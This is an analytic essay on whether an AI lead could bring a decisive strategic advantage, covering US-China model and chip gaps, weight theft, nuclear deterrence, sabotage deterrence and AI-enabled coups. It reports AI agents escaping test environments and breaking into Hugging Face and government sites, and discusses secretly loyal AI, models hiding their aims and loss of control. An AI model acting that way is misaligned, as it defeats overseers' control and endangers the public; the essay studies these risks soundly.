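The leading American companies are closer to one another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index when it was released on 9 November, beating the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had equated the four-month lag of open models in early 2026 with eight points on this index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, Anthropic's five-point lead was equivalent to about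 two and a half months. Even the order of the companies can be uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in April. A rival finishes an equally good model in June and releases it at once. The public record shows a lag of two months, but the leader had the ability five months before its rival. In general,

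private lead = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the rival held its model back.

A company's private lead, which includes unreleased models, matters more for a takeoff than its public lead, because the company can use a model to speed up its own research before releasing it. The private lead can also grow without any outward sign. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a release this autumn after safety incidents. If a company cancels a release but keeps using the model, its rivals appear closer than they are. METR examined unreleased models at Anthropic, but it measured the company's speed rather than its distance from competitors.

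### The gap in computing power

The United States leads by much more in AI chips than in AI models. About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a much smaller share of computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips and faces export controls.

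Epoch AI derived these shares mainly from customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The records show where a chip arrives, but not necessarily where it ends up or who uses it. For instance, a Chinese developer can rent chips in a third country. Other estimates of the ratio between the two countries are similar. Wang puts it at about seven to one and Parrack at about nine to one.

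The American lead in AI chips can also be measured in years. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If China's total computing power grew at that rate, it would take about 2.4 years to rise from a ninth of the present American level to that level. The lead in chips is thus several times as long as the lead in models. But a large change in who can buy new chips could quickly change each country's share of the total, because with sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the past year's chips make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold.

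Several companies split the American chips, so no single one has nine times China's computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. The speed-up is only about the square root of the computing advantage because some research has to happen in sequence.

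If Parrack is right, an American laboratory that gave up a three-month lead to work on safety could regain it in a little over three months. He therefore argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to slow its AI research. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies stay separate. A company with a fifth of the American total would have 1.8 times as much as all of China, but by the same square-root rule its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as that of a single national Chinese project.

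Chips also limit how much AI a country can use outside research. Parrack calculates that if China devoted half its computing power to research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power left for everything else as China would. If four American companies each matched it, the ratio would fall to 14. Either ratio is a far larger advantage than three months of model progress.

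### How followers stay close

Followers learn from what leaders publish, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's announcement of o1, and they hire people who have worked for the leaders. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries and that many frontier models have open weights. They take this as evidence that the world isn't yet in a real race to AGI, because they think such openness would be very unlikely in one. If they are right, today's gaps are small partly because of openness that a race would end. Followers can also lose researchers to leaders. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers go to work in America, where the pay is higher and chips are easier to get.

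A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of a leader's model, a technique called *distillation*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that large leads are hard to build, partly because followers can do this. The argument also holds that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so each advance at the frontier is harder than the step a follower has to take. But ordinary distillation requires querying the leader's model, so a company can prevent it by no longer selling access to its best models.

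Smuggling reduces the gap in chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) treats the roughly $3 billion difference as a sign of smuggling. The chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China by all routes. A server with eight Nvidia chips draws roughly ten kilowatts and costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so servers drawing 1.5 gigawatts would be worth tens of billions of dollars. If both estimates are right, the Malaysian route carried only a small part of the total.

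The United States is now trying to close several of these channels at once. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies are also acting against distillation. Tao cites a CNBC report that the combined measures could widen the gap through 2027, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Chinese analysts quoted by *Global Times* say tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power, while demand for affordable AI services in China could speed up the switch to Chinese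 chips.

These restrictions are a rough test of why followers have stayed so close. If the gap grows to nine months, copying and foreign chips were probably keeping it small. If it stays near three months, Chinese developers either have found ways around the rules or depend less on American technology than policymakers assumed.

### Stealing the model

A state that steals a model's weights gets the result of the leader's training run without repeating it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this makes a large lead very hard to keep. They use a five-level security scale, on which a company at level five could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would be a substantial challenge that could not be met within a few months. Parrack similarly calls the American lead "functionally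 illusory" if China can copy much of it overnight.

The argument is strong for the present, but stealing a model isn't enough for a country to match the leader. The country needs the skill to run and improve the model, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may supply some of that skill. It also needs chips, because with a ninth of the leader's computing power it could run only about a ninth as many copies.

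A stolen model also goes out of date. Suppose a rival steals the leader's newest model every three months. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software will be about 1.4 times as efficient as the stolen version by the next theft. If efficiency doubles every month, it will be eight times as efficient. To keep up, the rival would have to steal more often or use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

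The main reply is that theft will get harder once AI does the research. Kokotajlo expects few leaks when no human employee knows the details. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might help companies prevent theft reliably, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in their systems. But they say attackers will use AI too, and it is unclear which side will benefit more.

Automated research would remove people whom a rival could bribe or hire, but would add many AI agents with access to the company's secrets. Parrack describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and got into several government websites. OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents is a reason not to assume that an automated laboratory would keep its secrets, although these incidents weren't thefts of its models.

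### What the figures imply for the models

If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, a lead of three to nine months makes the leader's software 1.4 to 2.8 times as efficient as its rival's. This is far below the 1,000-fold gap used as an example of a decisive advantage, and would remain so unless progress sped up greatly during the lead.

The data are more useful for RAND's hardware gap. A ninefold advantage in chips is a gap of 2.2 in Sytsma's logarithmic units, while the longest simulated head start, combined with the highest possible draw, adds only 2.0 before any feedback or catch-up. On chips alone, the United States therefore already has a larger lead over China than any simulated head start creates directly. However, the model's hardware measure also includes electricity and data centres.

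The data aren't enough to determine whether technology gaps naturally close or are self-reinforcing, and most of RAND's results depend on that parameter. Open models were about three months behind in October 2025, four in early 2026 and three in December. These estimates use different indexes but show no clear trend, even though METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed over about the same period. If the lag in months stayed the same, followers must have sped up too.

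Parrack's estimate implies the lag should have grown. A laboratory that does research 1.9 times as fast as its rival pulls ahead by almost 11 months of the rival's progress every year. If the American advantage in chips was already having that effect, Chinese developers must have made up most of the difference by copying or by using their chips better. Alternatively, extra chips may not yet speed up research as much as Parrack estimates. Public lags reflect only the net result of the leader's new work and the follower's catching up, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart. They also provide no support for Sytsma's assumption that a leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after rivals have copied the rest.

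During rapid acceleration, a leading company that believed it was close to superintelligence might stop publishing, withdraw its best models from sale and guard its weights much more carefully. Suppose this ended all copying, and a rival started three months behind and did research at 1/1.9 of the leader's speed. After a year, the rival would need about 14 months at its own pace to reach the point the leader had already reached. If the rival could still steal each new model, the lag might stay at a few months.

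## From a lead in AI to military dominance

A rival that is 14 months behind in AI research still has its armed forces, its allies and perhaps its nuclear weapons. The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage only if its AI lets it overcome all of these, and the growth models do not cover that step. People who have studied that step rely mainly on historical comparisons and strategic reasoning, and have produced few numerical estimates.

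### The argument that a few months could be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI could bring military dominance in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that if AI automates AI research and improves itself quickly enough, it could go from roughly human level to far above it in a few months. The leader would then use the better AI to develop weapons. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner expects that within years, armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed", and that the leader could destroy a rival's military power without heavy losses, even if the rival had nuclear weapons.

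He uses the 1991 Gulf War to judge how large a technological lead would be decisive. According to *AGI as National Security*, a set of online notes on his argument, a lead of 20 to 30 years brought total dominance in that war, although the two sides were about equal in numbers. Superintelligence could fit a century of progress into a few years, which would create a much larger lead.

Kokotajlo's comparison with the Industrial Revolution gave a similar threshold of about 30 years. If military technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, a country would have to start two to three years ahead to gain a military lead of 20 to 30 years. American AI models seem to be only three to nine months ahead of China's, so military progress would have to be about 27 to 120 times as fast as usual to produce the same lead. Davidson and Houlden considered even a tenfold speed-up of AI progress unlikely,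 and weapons have to be built as well as designed.

Iraq is also a poor stand-in for China or Russia because it had no nuclear weapons. The coalition's lead consisted of equipment it had already bought in quantity and crews it had trained, and a laboratory with designs for better weapons has neither.

Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in AI could counter a rival's nuclear weapons, because AI could greatly improve missile defence and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival has. This part of his case depends on an industrial explosion, whose first stage would probably take years even if the AI arrived suddenly.

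Many experts reject the conclusion that a lead in AI would bring military dominance. Amadori and colleagues group their views under a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much of people's work but doesn't give any country weapons that let it prevail over all the others.

### Turning capability into forces

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and examines how it would affect the balance between the United States and China. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The country that had it would need to apply it to specific, valuable tasks that the AI could do cost-effectively compared with the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work at all.

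Stokes lists five ways AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and wider political effects. Some of these could weaken the country that gets AGI first. He also divides the race into phases, including one in which a single country has AGI. If AGI emerges gradually or out of sight, neither government may be sure when that phase begins.

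*Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), a report by Andrew Lohn for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the path from technology to victory as a chain of steps. A country first has to develop AI and deploy it. The AI must then provide a specific advantage over an opponent. Finally, the country needs a plan to turn that advantage into victory while the opponent does everything it can to prevent this.

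Lohn examines eight types of advantage, with examples from fields such as chess, athletics and finance. Depending on the use, better AI can be decisive, helpful, almost irrelevant or even harmful. He expects some decisive cases, but not many, because opponents will find countermeasures, the lead in AI may be too small and too brief, and other bottlenecks will remain. To take an invented example of a bottleneck, suppose AI halves the time an army needs to plan an operation, from two days to one. If moving the troops and ammunition takes three weeks, the operation starts only a day sooner.

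How large a lead a country needs also depends on what it wants to achieve. Lohn uses *dominance* to mean that the stronger side can impose its will and the weaker side can do little about it. He considers this the main American approach to AI so far. *Denial* means keeping opponents from reaching their goals, for instance through export controls. A lead much too small for dominance may be enough for denial.

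New forces also take years to build and learn to use, while ideas spread quickly. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, argues that rivals now reproduce AI breakthroughs within months or even weeks. The advantage then goes to whoever has the resources to build on a breakthrough and deploy it fastest.

Suppose a rival starts building its new forces when its AI reaches the level at which the leader started. The leader then has those forces to itself for a period of

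window = lead in AI + rival's building time − leader's building time.

In a hypothetical case where the leader is six months ahead in AI and both sides need four years to build, the window opens four years from now and lasts six months. If the rival needs only three and a half years, there is no window. This difference could matter a great deal for the United States, since robot factories take much longer to build in the West than in China. However, AI might shorten the leader's building time, and a software lead that grew during construction would lengthen the window.

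An OpenAI paper on international security illustrates how far research could outpace construction. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, and the field makes a century of progress in the following decade. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, undersea sensing would be 50 years beyond the level people had expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's service life.

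Such progress would threaten a country that depends on submarines designed decades earlier. But the country's opponent would also have to turn a century's worth of discoveries into working equipment, and its budgeting, manufacturing and training may not become ten times as fast. OpenAI's tenfold acceleration is also an assumption.

Better weapons can partly make up for having fewer of them. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares generations of AI with generations of combat aircraft. A country with mostly fifth-generation aircraft would do well against one with more second-generation aircraft. A leader in AI might therefore need fewer new weapons than its rival has old ones, though it would still have to produce them and keep them supplied.

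Not all military uses of AI would favour the side with the most capable system. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and others (2026), advises the American military to use AI in ways that exploit large numbers, deception, delegated command and resilience to cyberattack. A weaker country could pursue several of these too, and deception in particular could reduce the value of the leading country's better information.

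### The test of nuclear retaliation

The leader could have the best conventional forces in the world and still be unable to dominate a nuclear power, because deterrence works even against a stronger opponent. The United States might win an all-out war with China today, for instance, but it isn't willing to lose a major city to do so. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, for the leader to dominate a nuclear power, superintelligent AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrents and also bring a sudden leap in military capability, because otherwise other states could keep up or interfere before the leader's advantage was complete.

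An attacker who wanted to disarm a nuclear power would therefore need near-certain success. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that the attacker has to neutralise every weapon more or less at once, whereas the defender needs only a few to survive. Suppose there are n separate targets, and the attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

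chance that at least one survives = 1 − p^n.

| Number of targets | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

With 300 targets and a 99% success rate against each, the attacker should expect three to survive. To reduce the chance of any survivor to 1%, it could fail no more than about once in 30,000 attempts. Missile defence that stops 90% of whatever the surviving forces launch would raise the effective success rate to 99.9%. The chance of any retaliation getting through would then fall from 95% to 26%, which most governments would still find unacceptable.

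The independence assumption exaggerates the attacker's difficulty because failures usually come in groups. A flaw in the attack plan might spare a hundred weapons, while a breakdown in the defender's chain of command might prevent any from being launched. For the same average success rate, this makes complete success more likely than the table suggests and failure more catastrophic. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real arsenal, so its leaders would have to risk their cities on their AI's own estimate of how well the attack would go.

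In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib doubt that AI would make such an attack easy. They argue that nuclear weapons may resist interference partly because the weapons use old technology, are not connected to a network, and are kept in locations that states try to keep secret. Physics also limits what even a very intelligent machine can detect. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI might find a way around these obstacles. They think the most common mistake in such discussions is underrating AI, and the second most common is assuming that it can do anything.

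States would also adapt if they expected a rival to neutralise their weapons. They could let more people order a launch, or set up systems that retaliate automatically. Goldstein and Salib consider these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they would make an accidental or unauthorised launch much more likely. A country that seemed about to disarm its rivals could therefore end up in greater danger than before.

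Pimpale is less confident that deterrence will last. He argues that high costs, more than physical limits, have made a disarming attack impractical. In his example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. He thinks AI could cut the leader's military hardware costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, while its rival's costs stay the same. The rival could build more missiles, but the leader might be able to counter each one for less than the rival spent on it.

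His numbers don't quite support this. His example is an interceptor that costs $100,000, a hundredth of its earlier price. A tenfold reduction would cut the price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the outcome would then depend on which side could spend more.

Even a tenfold reduction is ambitious. Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration made up roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to eliminate 70% to 80% of the remaining costs, which include materials, components and physical labour. Pimpale thinks much of this further saving is possible, since many components are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them.

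Nuclear deterrence also does not prevent every war. As Goldstein and Salib note, American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a US threat to risk nuclear war over Ukraine would not have been credible. A country that led in AI might win one regional or proxy war after another without threatening any nuclear power's survival. If China were that country, the United States might be unable to stop it from expanding in the South China Sea but could still defend its own territory.

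Such a leader would fall short of Bostrom's complete world domination, though the difference might be small for countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that the stakes of the AI competition depend on whether deterrence survives. If it doesn't, they think AI could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate the others.

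### What rivals could do first

If a leader needs years to build its new forces, its rivals have years to stop it. The four researchers who described the dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines also modelled in 2025 how states would behave if AI advanced quickly and no international agreement restrained it. Their two main assumptions are that access to AI outweighs almost everything else in geopolitics, and that once AI does most AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive.

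They reason from these assumptions that the superpowers would race to build superintelligence with heavy state support. If the laggard could see or predict the leader's progress, it would eventually realise that it faced total defeat unless it acted soon. It would then attack the leader's AI programme, starting a hugely destructive war. If nobody attacked, the leader would build AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage. It would then either control this AI and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it, in which case humanity would be wiped out or permanently disempowered.

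Middle powers have little chance of winning the race to superintelligence and can't, on their own, make the superpowers stop. One option is to ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, which researchers have called the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. If, for example, the chances of these are 50%, 70% and 70%, the wager succeeds about one time in four. Even then, the middle power has no recourse if the superpower later violates its sovereignty.

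Those percentages are invented, because the model is a chain of reasoning and doesn't calculate how likely each outcome is. The model applies only if AI research is largely automated. The researchers consider the future much harder to predict if progress stalls before then, and they examine that case in less detail.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. Sytsma's model assumes that a leader's advantage can only grow, but the public lag between Chinese and American models doesn't yet support this. The second assumption, that access to AI will outweigh everything else, is wrong if Goldstein and Salib are right about nuclear weapons.

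In the model, the laggard has the strongest reason to strike once it is clear that the leader will win. This is a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would offer China a deal at that point, partly to avoid a desperate Chinese attack. Whether China would accept depends on whether it trusted a country that would soon be able to break its promises without consequences.

*The Manhattan Trap* explains why a rival might risk attacking a nuclear power. A full nuclear exchange would be at least as bad for the rival as losing the race. But the rival might hope that a limited attack wouldn't escalate, since the country it attacked would also want to avoid nuclear war. The leader can avoid this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe that they can still win. The argument for racing already assumes that states understand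 the stakes, and such a large project would be hard to hide. The remaining possibility is that rivals believe they can still win because the race is close, in which case the leader might lose.

The paper concludes that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather see everyone hold back than race alone, but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a state scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if only the other races. Let q be the probability that the other side holds back. Then

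holding back scores 1 + 3q, and racing scores 2 + q.

Holding back is the better choice for each side if the other is more likely than not to hold back too, so inspections that let each side check on the other could be enough to stop the race.

Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner would probably rank racing alone highest. If racing alone scores 4 and mutual restraint scores 3, each side scores one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting the other side to hold back is no longer a reason to do the same. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether winning would be safe, given the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of concentrating power at home.

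In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project through covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, attacks on data centres. They consider such sabotage relatively easy and think this form of deterrence already exists. The hope, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is that states may never try to seize supremacy if they expect sabotage.

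The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state can be sure that a nuclear attack has happened before it retaliates, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds. It must therefore know how close the rival is, which can be hard to judge even from inside a laboratory. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and could still only place the company's speed-up within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service might know much less and strike too late, or attack a project that posed no threat.

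*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* doubts that a balance based on threats of sabotage would stay stable. States would need a clear view of one another's projects and a reliable way to disrupt them. Both probably exist today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. A software intelligence explosion, for instance, would involve no new construction for a rival to notice. AI projects would also need security that keeps out terrorists but that other governments can still get past. The report rates the risk of war in such a world as high, as it does for a world where the United States races for dominance, but it rates the risk of losing control of AI somewhat lower.

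Pimpale argues that sabotage can also work only early, before the leader has trained the AI that gives it a large advantage, and that direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. He sees little hope in a treaty either, because a leader has no reason to sign one that benefits only the laggard. *The Manhattan Trap* presents agreements as more promising, arguing that the race is also very dangerous for the leader.

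Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones to target data centres, and say that many of the risks they studied were still notional when they began work in January 2026. Their model covers two rivals that each try to build up their own AI while degrading the other's. The resources a rival could target include chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. They haven't yet turned the model into a simulation, so it can't be used to estimate how long an attack would delay a leader. The length of the delay matters because destroying a data centre that a country can replace within months may not be worth starting a war.

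Governments might act on the belief that a lead in AI is decisive well before anyone knows whether it is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after AGI had emerged. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Stokes recommends that the United States hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

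In work for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy called *AGI Rideout* to make moving first less valuable. A country following it makes its own AI industry harder to disrupt and develops defences against its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race or attack. The strategy depends on fielding those defences in time, but they could face the same construction delays as a leader's new weapons.

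## From a leading country or company to a small group in control

Even if a country could overpower every rival, no small group would automatically control that power. In the United States, the president shares power with Congress and the courts, private companies build the most capable AI, and soldiers can refuse illegal orders. A few people would hold a decisive strategic advantage only if they took over the leading country or ran a company too powerful for any government to restrain.

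A small group could also seize the leading country first and dominate the rest of the world later. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson says he thinks that without a coup, the United States would be unlikely to dominate everyone else completely, because many powerful Americans care about trade and democracy and American companies would want to sell AI abroad. A dictator could overrule them and block much of the spread of AI that would otherwise limit the country's advantage.

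Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give the most detailed account of how a small group could take over a country. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

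Even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them might refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Plotters don't need most of the army, however. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. On AXRP, Davidson explains such cases with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. If the plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, and nobody contradicts them, soldiers can come to believe the announcement and side with the plotters, which makes it true. Davidson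 thinks control of a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### Three ways to do without supporters

A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to one person, which Davidson and colleagues call *singular loyalty*. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes to buy military robots during a confrontation with a rival. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so some carry out illegal orders. An American president would need neither secrecy nor better AI than anyone else to secure such loyalty, and could argue that robots should obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson isn't confident that the Constitution, as written, rules this out.

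An AI has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve its institution but works for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but only in basic ways that are easy to discover, and a company employee would find it hard to conceal such training from colleagues. That could change once AI does the company's research. A chief executive could tell the AI to make its successor secretly loyal, and each generation could then do the same to the next. The army might eventually buy robots designed by one of these secretly loyal AIs.

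The third risk factor is *exclusive access*, where a few people can use far more capable AI than everyone else. Rising costs could leave only one or two companies at the frontier, or a government could merge the leading companies into a single project. Within a company, executives could restrict the most dangerous models to themselves. Anthropic, for instance, at first gave only its own staff and selected outside organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Many researchers now have access to the best models because they need them for their work, but they would lose it if AI replaced them.

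Exclusive access to the AI might not be enough on its own for a small group to take control. Davidson thinks the most obvious way to use that access would be to ask the AI how to get systems loyal to the group into the army. Otherwise the group would have to hack the army's robots or secretly build its own.

A faster takeoff makes exclusive access more dangerous because companies use their models internally for months before they release them. Davidson and colleagues cite a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at the recent pace, within four months of AI taking over AI research. They compare that to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. An official or auditor who could use only released models would then be far behind the people inside the company. Takeoff speed matters less for a president who wants an army of loyal robots, since the military still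 has to buy and install them.

The 40% figure is about AI progress. Davidson and colleagues give no date for a coup and don't use a quantitative model to estimate its likelihood. On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, which he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might take two steps, each with a 40% chance, which multiplies to 16%, and then wondered whether to add together the chances of a coup by a president and a coup by a company.

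### Counting AI workers

Computing power limits how many people AI could replace. As *Counting AGIs* sets out,

number of AI workers = available computing power / computing power each worker needs.

Davidson and colleagues apply this to 2030, when they expect the largest AI company to have computing power equivalent to 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 10^23 operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. Working all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as an American employee, they would do the work of about 5 million to 50 billion people. By comparison, about 20 million people worldwide work in research and development.

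The chip forecast is ambitious but not absurd. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Reaching 100 million five years later would take growth of about 2.2-fold a year, and OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The uncertainty about the brain's computing power is much larger, spanning a factor of 10,000.

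Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* instead measures how much text the AI produces. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a day. A person's thoughts over an eight-hour day come to about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But AI often needs more tokens than a person for the same task. On METR's software tests, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's human work, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million.

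The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, less than a third of that median. But the 7 million counts only work on tasks that AI can already do, so OpenAI couldn't have replaced 7 million employees. The method based on the brain gives a far lower figure for the same company, about 100,000. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller, but its own numbers give a factor of about 70.)

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate, it would go from the equivalent of 7 million workers to 32 million in a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed.

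More efficient software lets a company run more AI workers without adding chips. If its software is 16 times as efficient as a rival's, it could run 16 times as many equally capable workers on the same number of chips.

A large AI workforce doesn't give its owner legal authority or physical force. Seven million digital workers can't issue a valid order to a regiment or guard a building unless somebody gives them the authority or the machines. The company that owns the workforce may not control the hardware it runs on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a government could shut down much of the workforce by ordering the data centres' owners to stop running it.

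### Whether one company could outgrow the world

In an appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson argues it is "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world, though he considers this less likely than a country doing so.

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, then protecting its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. AI also needs machines to act on the physical world, so the company would have to own more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, which is too much for the company to buy its way to a majority, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

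Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to expand it. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI it would double once a year. At that rate it reaches only $1.7 trillion in nine months and takes more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion. He originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, but later added that the company would have the technology available after a software intelligence explosion, which he thinks makes fast enough growth more plausible. A company might do better than a country in one respect, because it is easier to coordinate and could refuse deals that would spread its technology.

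Today's AI companies are tiny on this scale. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). Each figure is less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Revenue also overstates a company's share of world output, because output includes only the value a company adds to what it buys. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing power and infrastructure, so its value added was at most about half its revenue.

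Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and it grew ninefold in the next ten months. At that pace it would reach $50 trillion, half of today's world output, in less than another two and a half years. But $50 trillion is roughly what all the world's workers earn. At today's level of output, Anthropic could make that much from replacing workers only if it replaced all of them and charged as much as they were paid, with no competitor offering a lower price.

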